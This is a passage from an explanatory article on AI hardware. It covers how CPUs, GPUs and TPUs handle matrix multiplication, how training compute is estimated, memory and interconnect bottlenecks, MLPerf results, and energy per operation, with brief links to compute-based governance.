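# CPUs, GPUs and quantum computers as hardware for AI, and what the hardware means for governance

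## What AI asks of a computer

Nearly all artificial intelligence today runs on digital chips working together in data centres. An AI model is a long list of numbers, plus a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a question typed into a chatbot, to produce an output. Any digital computer can in principle follow the recipe, but the largest models take so much arithmetic to create that only an organisation with many thousands of specialised chips can do it in a reasonable time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research institute that tracks AI development, ranks these chips as the most important physical input to building and running AI systems. The United States restricts their sale to China, and several governments attach legal duties to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Whether such policies can work depends partly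 on the hardware, and so on the kind of work AI involves.

### Digital, analog and quantum machines

CPUs and GPUs are both digital processors. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor in a laptop or phone, designed to finish each sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many similar operations at once, an ability originally used to draw images on screens. Both kinds of chip store every number as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and change those bits by fixed logical rules. So do the chips that Google and Amazon design specifically for AI. Because a digital circuit only has to distinguish two states, a small disturbance in a voltage normally doesn't change the result.

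An analog computer instead uses a physical quantity that varies smoothly. On a slide rule, lengths represent the logarithms of numbers, so laying two lengths end to end multiplies the numbers. In an electrical device, a voltage can represent a number. The device's physics does the calculation directly, so any noise in the device affects the answer. A quantum computer holds its information in qubits, whose states can combine 0 and 1 in ways that no ordinary bit can, and some algorithms exploit this. "Substrate" here means the physical kind of machine that carries out a computation. A digital chip, an optical device and a quantum processor are different substrates, whereas a CPU and a GPU are two designs on the same substrate.

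Any general-purpose digital computer can run a program written for another, provided that it has enough memory for the intermediate results. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A programmer can translate the program into the second machine's basic steps, such as add, multiply, compare and store. A model trained on GPUs will therefore give the same answers on a CPU, apart from small rounding differences that arise when two chips add numbers in a different order. Even an old laptop could run a very large model by fetching it from disk piece by piece. The choice of hardware affects how much time, energy and money the computation takes. Quantum computers cannot compute anything that ordinary computers cannot, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though by known general methods the time grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

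This limits what a government can achieve by withholding fast chips. Withholding them can make training or running a model slower and more expensive for someone who has other digital computers, but cannot make it impossible in principle. The amount of arithmetic required determines how much slower the work is and whether the difference matters.

### Why a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication

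Modern AI models are neural networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers. Consider a very small layer with two inputs and three outputs. It has six weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output:

| | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Output 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Output 3 | −2 | 1 |

If the inputs are 2 and 5, the layer multiplies each input by its weight and adds along the row:

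- Output 1 = (1 × 2) + (3 × 5) = 17
- Output 2 = (4 × 2) + (0 × 5) = 8
- Output 3 = (−2 × 2) + (1 × 5) = 1

Mathematicians call a table of numbers like this a matrix, and the calculation is a matrix multiplication. No output depends on another, so three arithmetic units could compute all three at once. A real network also applies a simple function between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Most of the arithmetic is still matrix multiplication, because the function takes about one operation per output, while the multiplication takes operations for each weight, and in a layer with thousands of inputs every output has thousands of weights.

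Most of a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, are weights. The dimensions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model, published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), show how its parameters are distributed. The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 80 layers that each work on lists of 8,192 numbers. Each layer has a feed-forward block, which works like the small example above, and an attention block, which lets the model draw on earlier parts of the text. The feed-forward block has three matrices of 8,192 by 28,672, or about 705 million parameters in total, and the attention block has about 151 million. The 80 layers together have roughly 68.5 billion parameters, and the tables that convert text into lists of numbers and back have about 2 billion more.

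Matrix multiplication also suits computers unusually well. Multiplying two square matrices with 1,000 rows each takes about 2 billion operations but only 2 million input numbers, so the chip can use each number a thousand times. If the matrices are ten times as wide, the arithmetic grows a thousandfold but the data only a hundredfold, so larger multiplications make it easier to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, gives this as a large part of the reason AI developers favour designs built around matrix multiplication.

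### Operations, rates and precision

The usual unit for this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second, so it measures speed, while FLOP measures an amount of work. "Compute" refers to both the total work and the capacity to do it.

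By convention, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP. The small layer above needs only six multiplications and three additions, but the convention gives 12 FLOP, two for each weight. The difference is negligible when rows are thousands of numbers long.

Chips rarely reach the speed on their specification sheet. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each chip sustained about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of its rated maximum. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to filling gaps in its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Chips in these runs fall short of their maximum because they lose time to memory bottlenecks and network delays.

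Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Neural networks can work with coarse numbers. According to Epoch AI, common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second. Lower precision also saves memory. At 16 bits, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on one of Meta's H100s. At 4 bits, they take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one chip. Epoch AI expects few further gains from lowering precision because there are few bits left to cut.

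FLOP counts usually don't account for precision. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for it, so its database records 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers and 10^24 on 32-bit numbers as the same amount of compute. By the doubling rule, however, a suitable chip would finish the 8-bit work in about a quarter of the time.

### How many operations training takes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a sample of English, Llama 3's tokens averaged 3.94 characters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. A forward pass through the layers produces the prediction, a backward pass calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Inference, which means running the finished model, needs only forward passes and leaves the parameters fixed.

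The standard estimate of the work is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how language models improve with size, data and compute. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic operations for one weight when the model trains on one token.

In the forward pass, each weight multiplies an input and the result is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass starts from an error signal at each output, which measures how the error would change if that output rose slightly. Suppose these signals are 1, 0 and 2 in the small layer. The training program first computes a correction for each weight by multiplying the weight's input by the error signal at its output. For the weight that joins input 2 to output 3, the correction is 5 × 2 = 10. The program then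 adds this to the corrections from other tokens, so this step also takes two operations per weight. It also computes error signals for the previous layer by running the same weights in reverse. For input 1, the signal is (1 × 1) + (4 × 0) + (−2 × 2) = −3. Each weight again takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training therefore takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per weight for each token, while inference takes only the first 2.

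For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the Llama 3 model described above, the sum is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

At the speed Meta reported, 16,384 H100s would finish this training run in about 11 days. One H100 at the same speed would need 500 years. A processor that managed a trillion operations each second would need 200,000 years, so it could do the job only in principle. Inference, by contrast, takes about 140 billion FLOP per token, and users would have to put some 45 trillion tokens through the model before inference had used as much compute as training.

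The rule is an approximation, mainly because it leaves out some of the work in attention. Besides using its parameters, an attention block multiplies together matrices that it computes from the text, and this extra work grows with the square of the text's length. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the work more fully for two Llama 2 models reading 4,096 tokens at a time, and its totals were 12% and 13% above the rule's. The gap is wider for longer texts. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that in a model 8,192 numbers wide, the extra work equals all the other work at around 64,000 tokens. The rule is accurate enough for ordinary training. It gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta published the same figure, though it may have used the same formula.

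Two common practices complicate the count. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The formula should include only the parameters that a token uses, so training a model with a trillion parameters that uses 70 billion for each token takes about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model of 70 billion. The other practice is reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A model in this stage typically writes many attempted answers, and the training program reinforces the better ones. Every token of every attempt requires a forward pass, even if the program discards the attempt, so a count based only on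 the original text collection is too low.

### How fast training compute has grown

Developers often keep their parameter and token counts secret. Outsiders can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and a guess at utilisation. For example, OpenAI said that one image model took about 2,500 days of work on an Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the chip's rated speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI treats its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of three, and its most speculative ones, such as that for OpenAI's GPT-4, to within a factor of about 31.

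The trend is steep enough to be clear despite errors of that size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has increased about 10,000-fold over the period. The dashboard lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 80 times the 70-billion-parameter example. Training compute was growing at a similar rate well before chatbots. Epoch AI found that, for notable AI models of all kinds, it grew by an average factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024.

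Faster chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. The speed of a single AI chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. Developers have supplied the remaining factor of roughly three a year by using more chips at once and training for longer.

However, not all of the most capable models follow this curve. Sam McCandlish led the 2020 scaling study with Kaplan and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, he said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on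 the forum LessWrong. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which produce more capability from the same number of operations.

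## CPUs, GPUs and custom AI chips

Much of a large cluster's speed on the 70-billion-parameter training run described above comes from the number of chips it has. The rest comes from how each kind of chip divides its area between arithmetic and other work, such as storing data, fetching instructions and choosing the next one.

### How a CPU finishes one task quickly

In most ordinary programs, each step depends on the one before. A payroll program looks up an employee's record, checks whether the employee worked overtime, and follows one of two sets of instructions. Adding arithmetic units would hardly speed this up, because the delays come from fetching the record and from not knowing which instructions will follow the check.

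Reading a number from main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, long enough for a modern CPU core to execute several hundred instructions. Designers therefore devote much of the chip to caches, which are small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data. The nearest cache delivers a number in four or five clock cycles.

The overtime check causes a different delay. A core begins new instructions before it has finished earlier ones, so it reaches the check before the result is available. A circuit called a branch predictor records how the same check came out before and picks the likelier path, which the core then follows. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards that work and loses perhaps 15 or 20 cycles. Other circuits look ahead for instructions that don't depend on unfinished ones and run them early.

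This approach worked for decades and then nearly stopped producing gains. In a 2018 lecture cited in *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake's survey of current designs, the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson said that the speed of a CPU on a single sequence of instructions had grown by 52% a year in the 1980s but was growing by only 3% a year by then. They concluded that further gains would have to come from chips specialised for particular kinds of work.

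### How a GPU keeps thousands of threads busy

Matrix multiplication needs little of this machinery because the program reads its numbers in an order fixed in advance, which leaves almost nothing to predict. A GPU uses that chip space for more arithmetic units.

An H100 has 132 simple processors, each of which can hold 2,048 threads, for a total of about 270,000. A thread is one sequence of instructions with a few stored numbers of its own. In the small layer worked through earlier, a separate thread could compute each output. Threads run in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction at once on different data, so one set of control circuits serves 32 arithmetic units.

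GPUs handle slow memory differently from CPUs. When one group of threads has to wait for a number from memory, the processor switches to another group whose numbers have already arrived. Each read still takes the same time, but the arithmetic units stay busy if there are enough groups to switch between.

A GPU would run the payroll program badly. Each thread is slow, and if 20 threads in a group take one path and 12 take the other, the group has to run both paths in turn while some of its units sit idle.

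### Matrix units and the TPU's grid

Even on a GPU, an ordinary instruction performs only one multiplication and one addition per thread. Each time, the chip must fetch the two numbers to be multiplied and a running total. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices this way takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, and the chip must read 192 numbers. A matrix unit does the whole multiplication as one instruction, reading 16 numbers from each matrix and 16 running totals, or 48 in all. Nvidia introduced such units, which it calls Tensor Cores, in 2017. On an H100, the ordinary units can reach about 67 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, and the matrix units can reach 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Lower precision accounts for part of the difference.

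Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) took the idea further. The first version, in use from 2015, had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Each multiplier holds one weight while inputs move across the grid and sums move down it. The small layer from the previous section, with inputs 2 and 5, would need a grid of two rows and three columns:

1. Input 2 enters the top left cell, which holds the weight 1. The cell passes the product, 2, downwards and the input to the right.
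2. Input 5 enters the bottom left cell, which holds the weight 3. It adds 15 to the 2 from above, giving the first output, 17. Meanwhile the top middle cell computes 4 × 2 = 8.
3. The bottom middle cell adds 0 × 5 to that 8, giving the second output, 8. The top right cell computes −2 × 2 = −4.
4. The bottom right cell adds 1 × 5 to −4, giving the third output, 1.

The inputs for the next token can enter one step after the first token's, so every cell soon has work on each step. In the full-size grid, each input is read from memory once and used in 256 multiplications. Engineers call this design a systolic array, by analogy with the heart pumping blood in beats. It has no caches or branch predictors, and software has to schedule the movement of data in advance.

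GPUs and custom chips have since grown more alike. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia added circuits for moving blocks of a matrix between memories, then added a dedicated memory for running totals, and removed many of the graphics units from its data-centre chips. Amazon designed its Trainium chips around blocks of matrices from the start, which Chen and colleagues say made them very hard to program until recently.

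### Early measurements

Three studies from 2009 to 2017 did much to establish that AI should run on hardware other than CPUs. The ratios they reported apply only to the hardware of the time.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained an early type of neural network up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core CPU. For a network with 100 million parameters, training time fell from several weeks to about a day. Such ratios depend heavily on how much effort went into the CPU program. A year later Lee and colleagues at Intel, in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both a GPU and a quad-core CPU and found the GPU only 2.5 times faster on average. Intel, which makes CPUs, had an interest in that result, and many of the 14 calculations suited GPUs less well than neural networks do.

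The 2012 image-recognition network now known as AlexNet had a larger effect on the field, though Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton didn't build it to compare chips. They trained its 60 million parameters in five to six days on two graphics cards sold for video games. Because each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, they split the network between the two. In the ImageNet competition, where a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, the network was wrong on 15.3% of images and the runner-up on 26.2%.

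Google's study of its first TPU, by Jouppi and colleagues (2017), covered inference only. On six networks that represented 95% of the inference demand in Google's data centres, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than an Intel server CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU. Part of the gap came from a limit on response time. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, so the CPU and GPU could not wait to process many requests together and ran at about 40% of their best throughput, while the TPU reached 80%. The K80 was also an old design by 2017, and Nvidia responded that its newer P40 was about twice as fast as the TPU.

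### Timing the same training run today

Server CPUs now have matrix units too. Each core of Intel's Xeon 6980P, a 128-core processor released in 2024, can use these units to perform 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle. At its base rate of 2 billion cycles a second, the whole processor can reach 262 trillion FLOP/s. Its ordinary arithmetic units reach about 16 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. The table shows how long the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run would take if every machine sustained 40% of its maximum, close to what Meta achieved on its cluster.

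| Hardware | Maximum FLOP/s | Time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P, ordinary units | 1.6 × 10^13 | 30,000 years |
| Xeon 6980P, matrix units | 2.6 × 10^14 | 1,900 years |
| One H100 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 500 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^18 | 18 days |

A good server CPU is therefore within a factor of four of an H100, a far smaller gap than the early studies might suggest. The CPU comes this close mainly because of its matrix units, which make it 16 times faster than it would be without them. The comparison slightly favours the CPU, because the H100 dates from 2022 and Nvidia has released two generations since.

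Training also wouldn't fit in the memory of a single H100. Besides the weights, it has to store corrections and several running averages for each parameter. This typically takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, which would fill 14 H100s before any text was processed.

### What MLPerf measures

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the main public test for comparing current systems. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines the training score as the time a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset to a fixed level of quality. Without the quality target, a company could make its chips look fast by cutting precision until the model learned poorly. In the "Closed" division, which is meant for comparing hardware, every entrant has to use the same model. Entrants repeat each test, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the others,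 but results for most tests still vary by about 5%.

The tests stop long before a model would be useful. In version 5.0, training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model ended at a log perplexity of 5.6, which means that its predictions of the next token were about as uncertain as a choice among 270 equally likely tokens. Stopping this early is why a test of such a large model can take only minutes. The rules also let entrants choose how many chips they use, so the fastest time may belong to the largest system rather than the one with the fastest chips.

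Version 6.1, released on 16 November 2026, brought the first training results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation. NVIDIA (2026) compared its performance per chip with that of the previous year's GB300:

| Test | Chips | Vera Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671-billion-parameter language model | 1,024 | 2× |
| Qwen3.5, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| gpt-oss 20B, language model | 64 | 1.6× |
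| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language model | 72 | 1.6× |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5× |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4× |

Nvidia made these comparisons between two of its own products, though under common test rules. Vera Rubin had the fastest time on six of the seven tests. On the seventh, DeepSeek-V3, the fastest system was a cluster of 10,240 older GB300 chips, ten times as many chips as Nvidia used for its Vera Rubin entry.

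Adding more chips eventually brings diminishing returns. NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin kept over 97% of its efficiency on DeepSeek-V3 when the company went from 256 chips to 1,024. An AI-generated summary on the same page gives a training time of 8.03 minutes for 1,024 GB300s. In the previous round, in June, NVIDIA needed 2.02 minutes with 8,192 GB300s, so eight times as many chips made training about four times as fast. One reason is that large clusters process more text between adjustments to the weights, and beyond some amount the model learns less from each additional token.

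The results are less useful for comparing Nvidia's chips with Google's. Google (2026) published 10 results in this round, some on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and others on Nvidia chips it rents out. But only Nvidia's chips appeared in all seven tests.

### Why peak speed misleads

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it. Whether the arithmetic or the delivery of numbers sets the pace depends on the calculation's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson turned this into a simple rule in 2009, which they named the roofline model:

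achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph, the achievable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. An H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second between its memory and its arithmetic units, and its peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the graph flattens at 295 operations per byte.

Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers takes only one operation per 6 bytes moved, because each addition reads two numbers and writes one. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the H100 to at most 0.06% of its peak arithmetic speed. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes about 2,700 operations per byte, so the speed of the arithmetic units is the limit instead.

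Doing more arithmetic can even save time. FlashAttention, a method that Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes attention in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. During training, it recalculates some intermediate results because fetching stored copies would take longer. The method needs more FLOP than the usual one, but it trained the language model GPT-2 up to three times faster.

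### Generating text one token at a time

Memory speed often limits language models when they generate text. During training, thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together, so the chip can read each weight once and use it many times. When answering a question, a model produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Peake notes that every new token requires a full pass over the weights.

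A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits on an H100. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, which takes 21 milliseconds at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second, so one user can get at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token is 140 billion FLOP, which takes 0.07 milliseconds at the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would generate text no faster.

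The operator can use the idle time by serving many users together. The chip then reads each weight once and applies it to one token from each conversation. The reading still takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic grows by 0.07 milliseconds per user, so the two take equal time at about 295 users. Up to that number, each user still gets 48 tokens a second, and the total rises to about 14,000 tokens a second. Beyond it, the total stays the same and each user's share shrinks, so 590 users would get 24 tokens a second each.

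In *Transformer Inference Arithmetic*, kipply (2022) found that a very simple model of this kind fit measured speeds well. But this example leaves out the memory needed for the conversations themselves. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the chip stores intermediate results from the attention blocks, known as the KV cache. In Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter design, these come to 163,840 numbers per token, or 164 kilobytes at 8 bits. The 10 gigabytes left on the H100 hold about 61,000 tokens, enough for 15 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, far fewer than 295. With 15 users, the chip runs at around 4% of its peak speed. Batching doesn't help with the cache, since every conversation has its own.

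Measurements on a much larger system show the same trade-off between total output and the speed each user sees. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) discusses results that MLCommons published on 23 November for a Vera Rubin system. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens a second. With 1,536, total output was 61 times higher, but each user received 32 tokens a second, and some waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. A single figure for tokens per second doesn't show which of these conditions it was measured under.

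Long conversations are also why memory has become so important for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Their caches can outgrow the chip's own memory. Operators then move them to cheaper, slower memory or to disk, according to SemiAnalysis, rather than compute them again. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight Nvidia chips for eight hours. When the caches had to stay in the chips' memory, 60% of the work of reading prompts repeated earlier work. Adding shared flash storage raised output 3.7-fold on the same chips. WEKA sells such storage, and the gain would presumably have been smaller with shorter sessions.

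### Links between chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, and training them takes thousands of chips, so the speed of the connections between chips is another limit. The eight H100s in a typical server exchange data over direct links at up to 450 gigabytes a second in each direction per chip. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, the network between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second per chip.

The simplest way to train on many chips is to give each one a full copy of the model and different text, then average the corrections. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the corrections take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. With a standard averaging method, each chip sends about twice that, which would take 5.6 seconds over the network. If a cluster of 16,384 H100s processes 16 million tokens between adjustments, the arithmetic takes only about one second, so the chips would be idle most of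 the time.

Splitting each copy of the model across the eight chips in a server solves much of the problem. Each chip handles an eighth of the corrections and needs 0.7 seconds to exchange them. It can do much of the exchange while still computing. But the eight chips must combine their partial results inside every layer, which is practical only over the fast links. The same imbalance makes it harder to train one model across distant sites.

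When several chips generate text together, the delay of each exchange between them can matter more than the amount of data exchanged. If eight H100s share the 70-gigabyte model, each reads its part in 2.6 milliseconds per token. The chips must also combine their results about twice in each of the model's 80 layers. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the 160 exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds per token, even though they carry very little data.

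### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published an index on 9 November 2026 that tries to account for all of these limits. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index holds the workload fixed, models how much of it each system could serve, and expresses the result in units of GB300s.

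The rankings change a great deal. On the agent workloads in the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit FLOP/s are only 2.5 times as high. The links between chips explain part of this difference. Nvidia sells nearly the same chip in groups of 72 and in groups of eight, and in the index each chip in the larger group has 1.9 times the capacity of one in the smaller group.

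A rough calculation shows how such a gap can arise. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits takes up 500 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for conversations. A group of 72 GB300s, with 288 gigabytes each, has about 281 gigabytes left per chip, 16 times as much. The new system can therefore handle far more long conversations at once, even if its chips were no faster.

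Epoch AI then applied the index to its estimates of chip sales. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the newer chips' better memory and links.

The index models performance, so its results depend on the workloads Epoch AI chose. For short questions to a small model, which need little memory and few links, the GB300's lead should be much closer to its advantage in bandwidth or arithmetic. Still, the agent figures mean that counting chips by FLOP/s can miss most of what makes one system more useful than another. FLOP/s is a better guide for training, where arithmetic is more often the limit.

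### What CPUs still do

Every GPU server also contains CPUs. They start the GPUs' work, convert text into tokens, load training data and manage the network and storage. Nvidia designs its own CPUs for this purpose, including the "Vera" in Vera Rubin.

CPUs can also run models themselves, and the calculation above shows when this is reasonable. With its fastest supported memory, the Xeon 6980P can read about 845 gigabytes a second, enough to give one user of the 70-gigabyte model 12 tokens a second, a quarter of the H100's speed. *Intel Says Memory Bandwidth Drives AI Performance More Than Compute* (Killian, 2026) reports that Intel now stresses the importance of memory bandwidth when it discusses its server chips, which it has a commercial reason to do. But few companies use CPUs for large-scale inference. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) notes that Intel's Xeon was the only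 CPU entered on its own in the September 2026 round of MLPerf's inference tests.

AI agents have increased the work that CPUs do. When a coding agent compiles a program and runs its tests, a GPU generates the commands and a CPU executes them. Compilers, web browsers and databases are full of the branches and dependent steps that CPUs handle well. Reinforcement learning on such tasks repeats this CPU work for every attempt.

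This limits what faster AI chips can achieve. If an agent spends 40 minutes of an hour-long task generating text and 20 minutes running tools, an AI chip ten times as fast cuts the hour to 24 minutes, and even an infinitely fast chip would leave the 20 minutes of tool use. Counts of AI hardware usually leave out CPUs. Epoch AI, for example, excludes them from its database of more than 180 AI chips.

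### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas sometimes succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had developed backpropagation and networks for recognising images by the end of the 1980s, but these methods became dominant only after GPUs, developed for video games, made them practical to run. In the meantime, researchers put much of their effort into other approaches, which ran well on CPUs.

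The delay is hard to dispute. In 2012 researchers at Google trained a network with a billion parameters on 16,000 CPU cores across 1,000 machines. A year later Coates and colleagues trained one of the same size on three machines with GPUs. But AlexNet needed data as well as GPUs. It was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that did not exist in the 1980s.

Hooker's claim that specialised chips now hold back unusual ideas also has some support. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) examined capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition. Their basic operation resembles a standard one, but existing software had no fast version of it, so researchers could hardly test the idea at scale. Other researchers have changed their ideas to fit the chips. Mamba is a language model design that avoids standard attention. When Dao and Gu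 revised it in 2024, they reorganised its main calculation around matrix multiplication, which made that part two to eight times faster.

Mixtures of experts are a counterexample. Shazeer and colleagues, who brought the design to large language models in 2017, listed an obstacle: GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching. Sending each token to different experts also creates heavy traffic between chips. The design spread anyway because it saves so much arithmetic, and three of the seven tests in the latest MLPerf training round use it. Large groups of linked chips now handle this traffic well, and NVIDIA describes software that runs the exchanges at the same time as other computation.

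It is harder to show that hardware has made a worse idea win. The transformer is the obvious candidate, since its designers chose it partly because it can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, while the recurrent networks it replaced had to process them in order. But the transformer also had an advantage that didn't depend on chip speed, at least over recurrent networks. In their 2020 study of scaling, Kaplan and colleagues compared the two designs at equal numbers of parameters. The recurrent networks predicted tokens near the beginning of a text about as well as the transformer, but did worse on later ones. Nobody can run the same test on designs that were never developed because they would have been too slow on a GPU.

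## What a calculation costs in energy and money

Training a large model takes time, electricity and chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Engineers measure the energy use in joules per operation. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's power by its speed gives the energy per operation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs up to 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so at its peak each FLOP takes about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

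The matching measure for money is operations per dollar. Buyers often compare chips by speed per dollar of purchase price. At $25,000, the price Epoch AI uses in its sales estimates, an H100 provides about 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The cost of a calculation also depends on how long the chip lasts and how fully it is used. Over four years at 40% utilisation, each dollar spent on the chip buys about 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

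### Moving numbers costs more than multiplying them

In 2014, Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, published a widely used list of how much energy operations use on chips made with 45-nanometre technology. Jouppi and colleagues at Google extended the list to 7-nanometre chips in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021).

| Operation | Picojoules, 45 nm | Picojoules, 7 nm |
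|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Read 64 bits from a 1-megabyte memory on the chip | 100 | 14 |
| Read 64 bits from an AI chip's main memory | – | 250–450 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes roughly 60 to 110 picojoules, at least 180 times the energy needed to multiply it by another number. Newer technology has cut the energy needed for arithmetic by about two-thirds, but reading from a separate memory chip still means driving signals along comparatively long wires.

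Reusing each number therefore saves energy as well as time. In a multiplication of two matrices with 8,192 rows each, the chip does so much arithmetic per byte that main memory adds only about 0.02 picojoules per FLOP. When generating text for one user, a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs 2 to 4 joules per token to read its weights, but only about 0.01 joules for the arithmetic. If 15 users share each reading, it takes less than 0.3 joules per token. For comparison, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives measured totals equivalent to 0.4 to 7 joules per token, depending on the size of the model.

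Lower precision reduces the energy needed to move data and to do arithmetic. Moving an 8-bit number takes a quarter of the energy of moving a 32-bit one. The saving in arithmetic is larger because a multiplication circuit's size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. On a 7-nanometre chip, multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a nineteenth of the energy of multiplying 32-bit floating-point numbers.

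### How fast chips are improving

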